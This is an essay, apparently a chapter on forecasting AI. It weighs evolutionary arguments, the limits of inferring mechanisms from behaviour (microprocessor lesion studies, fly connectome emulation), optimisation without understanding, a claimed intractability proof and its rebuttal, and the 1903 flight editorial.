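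The oxygen calculation in this reply shows only that very slow transitions remain possible, which Mills and colleagues do not deny. A forecaster needs to know whether the late arrival of humans is evidence against intelligence being easy to evolve, and it is not if environmental delays explain it. In the invented example, Carter's reasoning would have lowered the probability of "easy" below 29%. Accepting the environmental explanation would return it to 29%, but would not give the forecaster positive evidence that intelligence is easy.

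### Which steps engineers would have to repeat

Even if intelligent life is extremely rare, AI may not be hard to build, because engineers do not have to repeat every step of evolution. They already have computers, so they do not need to create life or complex cells. If the unlikely steps all came before the first nervous systems, the estimates of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues could be entirely right and have almost no bearing on how hard AI is to build.

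In his slides, Shulman lists the three possibilities that the evidence from animals and dates leaves open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a simple nervous system. The early nervous system may have been a lucky design that allowed large brains. Or there may be a hard step between animals such as chimpanzees, crows and octopuses and humans.

If evolution was lucky to produce early neurons, engineers have an advantage over it because they can study animal nervous systems. If there was no hard step after that, Shulman suggests, a human-level machine might come soon after one with the abilities of a mouse or a chimpanzee. The evolutionary argument would be weakest if a hard step came shortly before humans. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention language as a candidate, since some linguists think it appeared suddenly and depends on an ability that other animals lack, to combine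 elements into larger structures without limit. Other researchers think language evolved gradually under selection, as eyes did.

The same uncertainty affects any forecast that uses the total effort of evolution as an upper limit on what AI will require. The limit holds if the steps that engineers have to repeat would usually succeed on a planet like Earth. If one of them succeeds on only one such planet in a million, repeating evolution's search would take about a million times as much effort as evolution took on Earth.

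## Why watching a capability does not reveal its mechanism

Engineers who watch an animal or a person can see what it does but not how it does it, because many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits several explanations and is not enough to determine which is true.

### Same output, different workings

For example, the sorting programs insertion sort and merge sort both put a list of numbers in ascending order. Insertion sort takes one number at a time and puts it in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. Both programs return the same output for every list, so someone who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot tell which one is running.

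An observer who timed a sorting program could narrow down which method it uses. Insertion sort needs about 250,000 comparisons for a shuffled list of 1,000 numbers, and merge sort needs at most about 9,000. Doubling the length of the list roughly quadruples the work for insertion sort but only slightly more than doubles it for merge sort. The observer could therefore rule out insertion sort, but could not distinguish merge sort from several other methods that slow down at the same rate.

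Neuroscientists often study such systems at three levels, a scheme that *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) credits to David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the steps it uses, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. The two sorting programs solve the same problem with different algorithms. A clerk with numbered cards could follow either algorithm, which would change only the implementation.

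In Marr's terms, a capability is described at the computational level, and its mechanism at the algorithmic and implementation levels. Functional reproduction has to match only the computational level, as the Haber-Bosch process does for biological nitrogen fixation.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

In *Vehicles* (1984), the Italian cyberneticist Valentino Braitenberg argued that inventing a mechanism is much easier than inferring one from behaviour. He called this the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", according to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's introduction to a simulator of the book's imaginary machines.

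One of these vehicles has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each with its own motor. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, which turns its wheel faster as the light gets brighter. If a lamp stands ahead and to the left, the left sensor gets more light, so the right wheel turns faster than the left and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. Both wheels speed up as the vehicle gets closer, and it rams the lamp. A spectator might think the vehicle had recognised the lamp and decided to attack it. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes Braitenberg's warning: "When we analyze a mechanism we tend to over estimate its complexity."

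The spectator could also guess the wrong wiring. Suppose each wire runs to the wheel on its own side and slows that wheel as the light gets brighter. This vehicle also turns towards the lamp, but comes to rest in front of it. Someone who saw only the turn could not tell which wiring the vehicle had. *Braitenberg Vehicles explore Reality*, which describes real robots of this kind, says that changing the pattern of slowing connections is enough to reverse a robot's behaviour.

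Braitenberg's claim that building a mechanism is easier than inferring one from behaviour fails in some cases. He could accept whatever behaviour his mechanisms produced, but an engineer usually has to find a mechanism that produces a required behaviour, which can be harder than analysis. Chemists know which atoms make up the active cluster of nitrogenase, for example, but still cannot build a practical substitute. The claim also assumes that the analyst sees only behaviour. Anyone who opened Braitenberg's vehicle would find two wires and quickly understand how it works.

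### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Neuroscientists study brains by methods such as recording from cells and damaging parts of the tissue. Jonas and Kording tested whether their methods would explain a device that engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers, which is almost identical to the one in an early Atari games console. An earlier team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors. That team's simulator shows the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as one of the chip's behaviours.

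The researchers knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or adds numbers held in small stores called registers. A few transistors make up a logic gate, and several gates make up a circuit that adds.

In the lesion test, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one, while the rest made no difference. Those 186 do simple jobs, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game, but a researcher who found this pattern in a brain might conclude that some of them were specialised for Donkey Kong.

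Jonas and Kording also looked for correlations, with mixed results:

- *Single transistors.* Some switched most often when the last pixel drawn had a certain brightness, much as some brain cells respond to certain sights. None of the five examples they present had a direct role in setting brightness.
- *Groups of transistors.* Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggested that transistors worked independently. That assumption failed badly when used to predict how 64 of them switched together.
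- *Influence between regions.* They tested whether one region's past activity helped to predict another's. This correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.
- *The whole chip.* They reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

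The methods found some real signals and a few real connections, but they did not recover the cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions, or how gates combine into adders and registers. Jonas and Kording had complete, noiseless data, so collecting more would not have helped.

Many of the differences between a chip and a brain should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one type of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and it behaves the same way every time. But other differences make the chip a questionable test. Jonas and Kording accept that studying single-cell responses may suit brains better, because brain areas are more specialised, although they suspect that this specialisation is partly an illusion.

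The lesion test is open to a more serious version of the objection. A console's games are stored as programs on cartridges, and its general-purpose processor runs whichever one is inserted, so no transistor could be specific to Donkey Kong. Learning, by contrast, changes an animal's brain itself, so damage to one part of the brain may well remove one particular ability. The test was also crude because it only ran the games through startup, and Jonas and Kording think lesions would have meant more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running.

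These objections weaken the comparison with brains, but they don't remove all doubt about the methods. Several tests gave results that looked like findings about real brains but were misleading about the chip. Jonas and Kording could recognise the errors only because they already knew how the chip worked, and nobody has that knowledge of a brain.

### Is a complete wiring map enough?

The team that photographed the chip had copied it well enough to run commercial games, without any of this analysis. They needed the chip's wiring and the behaviour of a single transistor, which engineers already knew. If the same approach worked for brains, neuroscientists could copy one without understanding how it works.

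Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring map, or *connectome*, of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, but its connectome has not been enough to predict what they do. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites recent recordings in which the worm's anatomical connections alone poorly predicted how activity spread. Some of its neurons also signal by releasing chemicals outside the synapses, the junctions that a connectome records.

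According to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, a connectome also omits the electrical properties of neurons, and it gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he calls the wiring a "partial, but important" set of constraints on a simulation.

The fruit fly is a much larger test case. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, estimate that the fly's nervous system has about 10⁸ synapses, compared with 10³ to 10⁴ for worms and sea squirts. Shiu and colleagues built a deliberately simple model from the adult fly brain connectome of 2024, which has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. All the neurons have the same electrical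 properties, which the team took from earlier work. The team also used predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse.

They then stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons. In every simulation, activity spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in only one of 100 simulations, so the response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

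The team also tested predictions on living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The study tested 164 predictions in all, including some about taste and the grooming of antennae, and 91% were correct.

That figure needs careful interpretation because most of the 106 types have no effect on the proboscis. Predicting "no extension" every time would have been right for 92 types (87%) but missed all 14 that did have an effect. Without this experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%.

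The model's errors suggest what a wiring diagram leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so activating a neuron that inhibits others has no effect unless those others are already active. Shiu and colleagues think this explains their wrong prediction for a cell type called Phantom. Another cell type, Usnea, probably uses signalling molecules that the model omits. The model also leaves out hunger and learning.

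Wiring and some knowledge of the neurons were enough to predict a good deal about two fairly simple behaviours. It is less clear that this would work for people. Mineault notes that wiring differs little from one fly to another and largely determines what a fly's brain does, whereas learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex.

Biologists are also making progress in analysing how flies walk. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* describes two studies suggesting that the fly's nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, has a dedicated network for rhythmic walking. This network lets even headless flies walk. Biologists had struggled to find such a circuit in any animal, and engineers had built walking robots long before these studies.

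### What brain-emulation work has shown by 2026

*Brain emulation* means copying a brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce what it does. On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg of Eon Systems announced that the company had done this for a fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), he claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for a simulated insect whose brain model controlled a virtual body.

The 91% matches the score that Shiu and colleagues reported for their 2024 model, which had no body. It measures how often predictions about neural circuits agreed with experiments, not how closely a virtual fly behaves like a real one. In tests on living flies, the 2024 model was right about 101 of 106 neuron types, or 95%. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* misreported this as 95% accuracy in predicting a simulated fly's movements.

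Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. The virtual fly walks using controllers that researchers had trained to imitate real flies. The brain model steers these controllers through only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from a fly's brain to its body. The team chose by hand how strongly each signal affects movement, and they call the fly's visual activity "decorative" because it has little influence on its behaviour. They also write that their results do not prove that structure alone can recover a fly's full range of behaviour. The account gives no accuracy figure for the fly with a body.

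Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 work and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). A stricter test would look for activity that the video could not show. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether the model reproduced a known sign of working memory, the patch of activity that moves around a ring of neurons as a real fly turns.

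A simulated body that walks is weak evidence that the brain model attached to it is accurate. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body and got the fly to walk, even though worms have no legs. They trained the link between the model and the body with deep reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a network by trial and error to raise a score.

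Brunton and colleagues suggested that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, but a reviewer for the journal *eLife* pointed out that they had not tried one. Other reviewers noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm. Shiu and colleagues had compared real and shuffled wiring in the brain model alone, but Eon's account includes no such comparison for the fly with a body. Janelia, an American research campus, has a virtual fly that does not use a brain map. A network trained on recordings of real flies controls its walking and flight, according to Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*.

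Similar claims appeared in September 2026, after Google and Janelia released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord with more than 166,000 neurons. Programmers connected the map to video games including Doom and Beat Saber. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, took the results to show that a mapped brain can process arbitrary sensory data and make functional decisions. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration worked on only one music track, according to the programmer who made it. In other demonstrations, programmers had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and the connectome itself contributed little.

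Tests have shown that a model predicts parts of a fly's feeding and grooming circuits. Nobody has yet shown that a simulated brain produces the full behaviour of a fly by its own activity.

### Must AI wait for neuroscience?

The work on chips, worms and flies gives some support to the claims that nobody understands the human brain and that understanding it will take many decades. It does not follow that human-level AI is many decades away, because engineers may not have to use the brain's own mechanism. If many mechanisms can produce the same capability, engineers need to find only one. They can also train a system without first understanding how it will work. OpenAI trained GPT-4 without a wiring map of a human brain, because no such map exists.

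Brain emulation is one possible route to AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives it a 20% chance of producing human-level AI by 2060, gives all other routes together 40%, and treats the two as independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 52%. If the forecaster assumed that AI required emulation, the forecast would fall to 20%. If the other routes depend partly on discoveries about the brain, the two chances are not independent, and a delay in neuroscience would lower both.

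Progress on emulation may also be slow partly because few people work on it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of brain emulation. The tools are improving, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that researchers can record about 100 times as many neurons at once in small animals as they could 25 years ago. More money and staff could speed up progress, so the pace so far is an uncertain guide to the future.

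Underdetermination is not a reason to expect AI soon, either. There may be many ways to build a general intelligence, all of them hard to find, and watching people think does not show engineers how to find one. The 40% in the example has to be based on evidence about what engineers can build with the methods they have.

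## Building a capability without understanding its mechanism

AI engineers' main method is *optimisation*. They choose a numerical measure of success and have a computer adjust the many numbers in a flexible system until the system scores well. The result is a working mechanism that nobody wrote down and its makers may not understand. Braitenberg accepted whatever his vehicles happened to do, but an engineer using optimisation chooses the behaviour first and has a computer search for a mechanism that produces it. Copying is another way to build without understanding, as when biologists made synthetic cells with copied genomes.

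### How a computer finds a mechanism

In modern AI the flexible system is usually a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) describes how training works. A *loss function* measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. *Gradient descent* then adjusts the strength of each connection slightly, in whichever direction would reduce the loss, and repeats this many times.

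A program that multiplies its input by a single adjustable number, *w*, shows the steps. Its one training example has an input of 2 and a correct output of 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error shows that *w* should go up. With a step size of 0.1, *w* moves to 2.6, which cuts the error to 0.64, and then to 2.92, which cuts it to about 0.03. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, although nobody told the program to multiply by three.

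Anyone can read off what this program has learned, but a large language model has billions of such numbers, and listing them explains very little. Even a tiny optimised system can be baffling. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives an example in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit of 37 logic gates, which did a job that seemed impossible with so few parts. The circuit behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. It did not use all its transistors as on-off switches, and some of its parts seemed to influence one another through electromagnetic fields or the power supply. Thompson did not try to explain in his paper how the circuit worked.

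### AlphaFold and protein folding

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known scientific example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 contest to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, AlphaFold 2 was about as accurate as experiment for many proteins.

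DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, a neural network, on roughly 170,000 measured protein structures from a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The network takes a protein's sequence of amino acids, together with the sequences of related proteins from other species, and predicts where the protein's atoms will be. Training reduced the difference between the predicted and measured positions.

In a cell, a protein chain folds as its atoms attract and repel one another. AlphaFold predicts the chain's final shape, but not which parts fold first, what shapes it passes through or how long folding takes. A chemist designing a drug to fit an enzyme may not need these details, but a biologist studying how proteins misfold needs them.

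AlphaFold also relies on the sequences of related proteins in other species, which play no part when a protein folds in a cell. If two amino acids touch in the finished shape, mutations in one often accompany mutations in the other over the course of evolution. Pairs that vary together across species are therefore a clue to which parts of the chain lie close together. AlphaFold has reproduced the step from sequence to shape by a different mechanism, and it is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

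The project used a great deal of scientific knowledge, even though biologists did not have to work out how proteins fold first. Laboratories had spent decades measuring the structures in the archive. The designers also built some geometry into the network, such as the rule that rotating a protein does not change its shape.

### Byrnes's argument about the brain

Byrnes applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities. He argues that the brain probably does some useful things in ways that nobody will be able to explain in practice. Evolution keeps whatever works, including side effects of a cell's chemistry or stretching, and the parts may interact in ways that have no simpler description than a full simulation. Ozkirli (2025) offers some support in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*,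 arguing that complexity may limit how well researchers can ever link behaviour to brain measurements.

But Byrnes thinks engineers can avoid this problem. If a brain circuit does something useful, he argues, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary code that does the same thing. His example is a cluster of about thirty neurons in crabs and lobsters that produces a rhythm. Biologists have its wiring diagram and have studied it for decades. They still cannot fully explain how it works, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code.

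Byrnes expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the complete design of a worm with 100 neurons. Any detail of the worm might be an accident, or it might help in a situation that comes up once in five generations, and biologists could hardly tell which. Human intelligence is easier to specify, because people can list the abilities they want, such as holding a conversation or inventing a technology.

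The lobster example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a rhythm is unusually easy to specify and to program. Many tasks are easy to specify but hard to program. For example, nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the prime factors of very large numbers. Byrnes considers the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, most important for intelligence, but he can describe its task only in outline. It learns patterns, builds a predictive model and uses the model to choose actions that increase reward. He says researchers understand some of the techniques it uses but not others. The ones they don't understand could be the hard part of building AI.

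Byrnes is less confident that his claim holds for the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct might help in 500 common situations and do harm in another 499. He also calls his expectation of AGI within a few decades a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". His argument is a further reason to think that engineers need not wait for neuroscience before building AI, but it does not show how much they have to know.

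### Sutton's claim and what designers still supply

Byrnes expects engineers to find an understandable account of what the brain computes and then write code for it. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks even this is too much design. He argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that during 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use ever more computation ended up beating methods built on human knowledge, because computation kept getting cheaper. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation.

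He draws his evidence from four fields. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, though learning through self-play had a larger role. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from examples replaced methods that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

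These successes came in four fields where researchers could easily tell whether a program had done well. The pattern is less certain to hold for abilities that are hard to score, or if computation stops getting cheaper. Sutton also accepts that vision networks still have some built-in structure, including *convolution*, which makes a network process every small area of an image the same way.

Designers also have to turn the capability they want into a task a network can learn. Rothschild thinks popular accounts, which credit faster hardware and more data, underrate this work. In his main examples, researchers found a prediction task whose correct answers they could produce without having a person label each example.

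| Capability | What the network learns to predict | Where the correct answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text | The next piece of a text | The text itself |
| Generating images | The random noise in a spoiled picture | The program that added the noise |
| Playing chess | How promising a position is | The network's own later estimates |
| Finding protein shapes | The positions of the atoms | Laboratory measurements |

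Chess needed the most ingenuity, because a game ends in a win, loss or draw after dozens of moves, and the result does not show which moves were good. *Temporal-difference learning* solves this by comparing the network's estimates of its chance of winning at different points in the game. Suppose the estimate is 50% and, a move later, 70%. Training then raises the earlier estimate slightly, perhaps to 52%. Over many games, information about the final result spreads back to the estimates for the opening moves.

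Some problems have no known reformulation of this kind. According to Rothschild, deep networks still do not recover Newton's laws from observations of objects that obey them, even with extensive data. The measure of success also has to reward what the designer wants. A network that learns only to predict text will learn common mistakes as well as facts, since both appear in the text.

Designing the network's structure, or *architecture*, takes knowledge too. Rothschild argues that convolution, which engineers modelled on the mammalian visual system, made it feasible to train networks to recognise objects. Later vision networks did well with much less built-in structure once they had enough images to learn from, which supports Sutton's view. But those networks used the transformer, another architecture that researchers had to invent.

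Optimisation therefore lets people build a capability without knowing its mechanism, but they still need to know a suitable objective, source of data and architecture. For language, the objective was very simple, though few people expected it to produce such a wide range of abilities. A forecaster cannot assume that equally simple objectives will, or will not, produce the remaining human abilities.

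### A claimed proof that learning human behaviour is infeasible

Some critics argue that learning cannot produce human-level AI, whatever objective the designer picks. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that building AI with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally *intractable*. Roughly, a problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. For a problem of size *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs more than 10³⁰.

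"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" accepts that human thought is a form of computation, so human-like AI is possible in principle. It disputes the further claim that such AI is feasible in practice, or even inevitable. The paper describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions, with error-free data on human behaviour and any learning method she wants, including ones not yet invented.

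Her learning problem, *AI-by-Learning*, has these parts:

- A situation *s* is a string of *n* zeros and ones, and a behaviour is a shorter or longer string of fixed length. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*.
- The engineer can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*, which determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour occurs.
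- She has to find a program, no longer than a given limit *K*, for an algorithm *A* that chooses a behaviour in each situation.

She succeeds if, with at least a small probability δ(*n*), her method produces an algorithm that satisfies this condition:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the algorithm does something human-like in a situation drawn from *D*. The fraction on the right is the chance that a randomly picked behaviour is human-like, and ε(*n*) is a small margin above that chance. If people might show 64 of 1,024 possible behaviours, random choice succeeds 6.25% of the time. With a margin of 0.01 percentage points, the algorithm would need to succeed only 6.26% of the time. The margin ε(*n*) and the probability δ(*n*) may both shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*.

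Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately chose this very low standard. They argue that if meeting it is infeasible even under ideal conditions, the engineer's real task must be harder still.

The proof is a *reduction*. It shows that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also solve *Perfect-vs-Chance*, a problem known to be intractable. In this second problem, the solver also gets examples from a distribution, but each answer is a single 0 or 1. The solver knows that either an efficient program of at most a given size always gets the answer right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing, and must decide which is true. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no fast method can do this.

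Suppose someone did have a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the inputs as situations and the answers, 0 or 1, as behaviours.
2. Run the learning method on examples from the distribution to get a program.
3. Test that program on fresh examples.
4. Repeat the process many times and keep the program that scores best.
5. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

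If a perfect program exists, each run has at least a small chance of finding something better than guessing, so enough runs will almost certainly succeed. If that chance is 1% per run, for example, the probability that 500 runs all fail is about 0.7%. If no program beats guessing, the learning method cannot find one. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

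Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a complete part of one, such as language or perception. They call existing systems "decoys", which look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They add that these systems fail even the theorem's low standard.

### Guerzhoy's reply

The reduction works only if the learning method can handle whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that *D* means the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, but any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently in the proof. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on some of these other distributions, in which case it would not help solve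 Perfect-vs-Chance.

This matters because human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players mostly make legal moves, for example, and photographs contain objects made of smaller parts. Guerzhoy compares the proof with a claim about logic puzzles. No known method quickly solves every puzzle in which someone must choose "true" or "false" for each variable to satisfy a list of conditions. But if each condition involves at most two variables, a computer can solve the puzzle quickly, so to show that a particular puzzle is hard, one has to examine that puzzle.

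Guerzhoy also points out that someone could replace "human-like AI" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although researchers trained a network to do it in 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that photographs of a fixed size are a small case, and that their theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex. That answer would not work for Guerzhoy's other example, deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below a threshold. The same substitution works for this task, which remains easy however large the image gets.

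He discusses two ways to rescue the proof. One is to stress that it uses only distributions a computer can sample efficiently, a point he finds in the paper and in a social media post by van Rooij. He replies that this condition is far too weak to pick out human behaviour. It allows, for instance, behaviours produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input until the output looks random.

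The other is to argue that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so human behaviour includes functions that are as hard to learn as any. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have limited working memory and use pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include their written steps, learning may become much easier. Without them, the task may become artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key.

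Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a detailed answer to the objection about *D*, but they have not given up their conclusion. In a 2026 article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest still describe AI systems as decoys and cite the 2024 paper in support.

### What the theorem rules out

The objection in Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) is correct, and it defeats the main claim. The theorem rules out a single fast method that can learn from every efficiently sampled distribution for which a good enough program exists. It does not rule out a method that suits human behaviour in particular, because it uses no facts about human behaviour. Guerzhoy adds that results of this kind rest on assumptions about computation that are widely believed but unproven.

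The claim that existing systems fall below the theorem's standard is also hard to believe. Nearly all random strings of letters are gibberish, so a chatbot that gives a plausible human reply in even one ordinary conversation out of ten is far above chance. Van Rooij and colleagues can predict that performance will collapse as situations become more complex, but this does not follow from the proof, and researchers would have to test it.

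The theorem also concerns only the imitation of human behaviour. A chess program can beat every human player without making the moves that people make, and a system that learns from the results of its own games doesn't need a sample of human behaviour. Even a sound proof that imitation is infeasible would not rule out reproducing the same function by other methods.

Guerzhoy does not prove that human-level AI is learnable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI is inevitable, and he accepts that researchers may never find a suitable network structure.

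Guerzhoy's 2026 paper adds an argument from the existence of human beings. If no physical process could feasibly produce creatures with human language, then either the usual assumptions about computation are wrong or the Earth was exponentially lucky. He finds such luck much harder to believe. But the observation selection effect weakens this argument, as it does the evolutionary one. Evolving language was also a different problem from learning to imitate people who already speak, so either could be feasible without the other.

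### Do trained networks work like brains?

Getting the same results as people does not by itself show that a trained network has found the same mechanism, though it might have. Van Rooij and colleagues note that the number of possible explanations multiplies across levels, so if ten algorithms could produce a behaviour and a brain could carry out each in ten ways, there are a hundred candidates.

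Researchers can narrow the list by comparing activity inside a network with recordings from a brain, but they need to know how close a match to expect. In an interview with The Transmitter (2025), the researcher Aran Nayebi pointed out that two brains of the same species differ even in the same area and with the same stimulus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network predicts 60% of the variation in one mouse's recordings. If recordings from a second mouse predict only 62%, the network is nearly as good a match as another mouse, but if they predict 90%, the network doesn't capture something that mice share.

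The choice of task also affects how a network compares with people. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) reviews evidence that people can behave and use their brain systems differently in natural conditions than in simplified experiments. A network that matches people on a simple laboratory task may therefore have little in common with them elsewhere. The paper recommends giving models tasks closer to those the natural system solves.

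Some of the best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from how brains and artificial neural networks learn. Rothschild cites research showing that dopamine signals in mammals' brains track the difference between expected and actual reward, much as temporal-difference learning does. He also mentions the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong, which resembles how language models learn from text. But he lists large differences. AI systems train on far more data than any person encounters, they fail in ways that people don't, and nobody has found a biological version of the algorithm that adjusts the connections in artificial networks.

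Even if two systems learned by correcting their errors in the same way, they could end up with different mechanisms because their structures and experiences differed. Rothschild also separates the slow process of training from the way a trained network handles a new problem, which can look much more like reasoning than like conditioning.

For many uses the difference in mechanism doesn't matter, but it affects how reliably test results predict performance in new conditions. AlphaFold is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, though how a protein folds in the cell doesn't depend on whether biologists have catalogued its relatives. Similarly, a network that matches people on a set of tests may fail on other problems that people find no harder than those tests.

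## How flight was reproduced, and what it is evidence for

On 7 October 1903, a catapult on a houseboat launched a full-sized piloted aeroplane over the Potomac River, and it came down in the water about a hundred yards away. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had designed it. Two days later, The New York Times suggested in an unsigned editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in "from one million to ten million years". The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial, according to EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, which also reports that the physicist Lord Kelvin said in 1902 that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. Unlike Kelvin's remark, the editorial gives its reasoning, which starts from the time birds took to evolve.

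### From the evolution of wings to a date

According to the editorial, Langley's equations were probably right, but wood, iron and canvas never match the calculation exactly, and a flying machine tolerates hardly any error. Nature, by its account, corrects such errors over many generations. It estimated that a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to become a good flier, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. Its estimates for a machine were a thousand times longer, one million and ten million years, because a machine's matter is "passive", whereas a bird that wants to fly keeps trying until it can.

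The editorial gives no basis for that factor of a thousand. Its figures for birds are also guesses, and far too low, since wings evolved over millions of years. Ten million years for the bird, multiplied by a thousand, would give ten billion years for the machine, more than twice the age of the Earth.

The editorial's main error is to treat the time evolution took as a measure of the work engineers have to do. Evolution can test a change to a wing only as fast as birds hatch, breed and die. An engineer can test a change in an afternoon, record the result and use it in the next design. The editorial also credits the bird with effort and the machine with none, which overlooks both the people building the machine and the fact that a bird's efforts don't change the wings its chicks inherit. It treats evolution's time as a lower bound on the time engineers need and then multiplies it, whereas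 Shulman treats evolution's effort as an upper bound on the effort they need.

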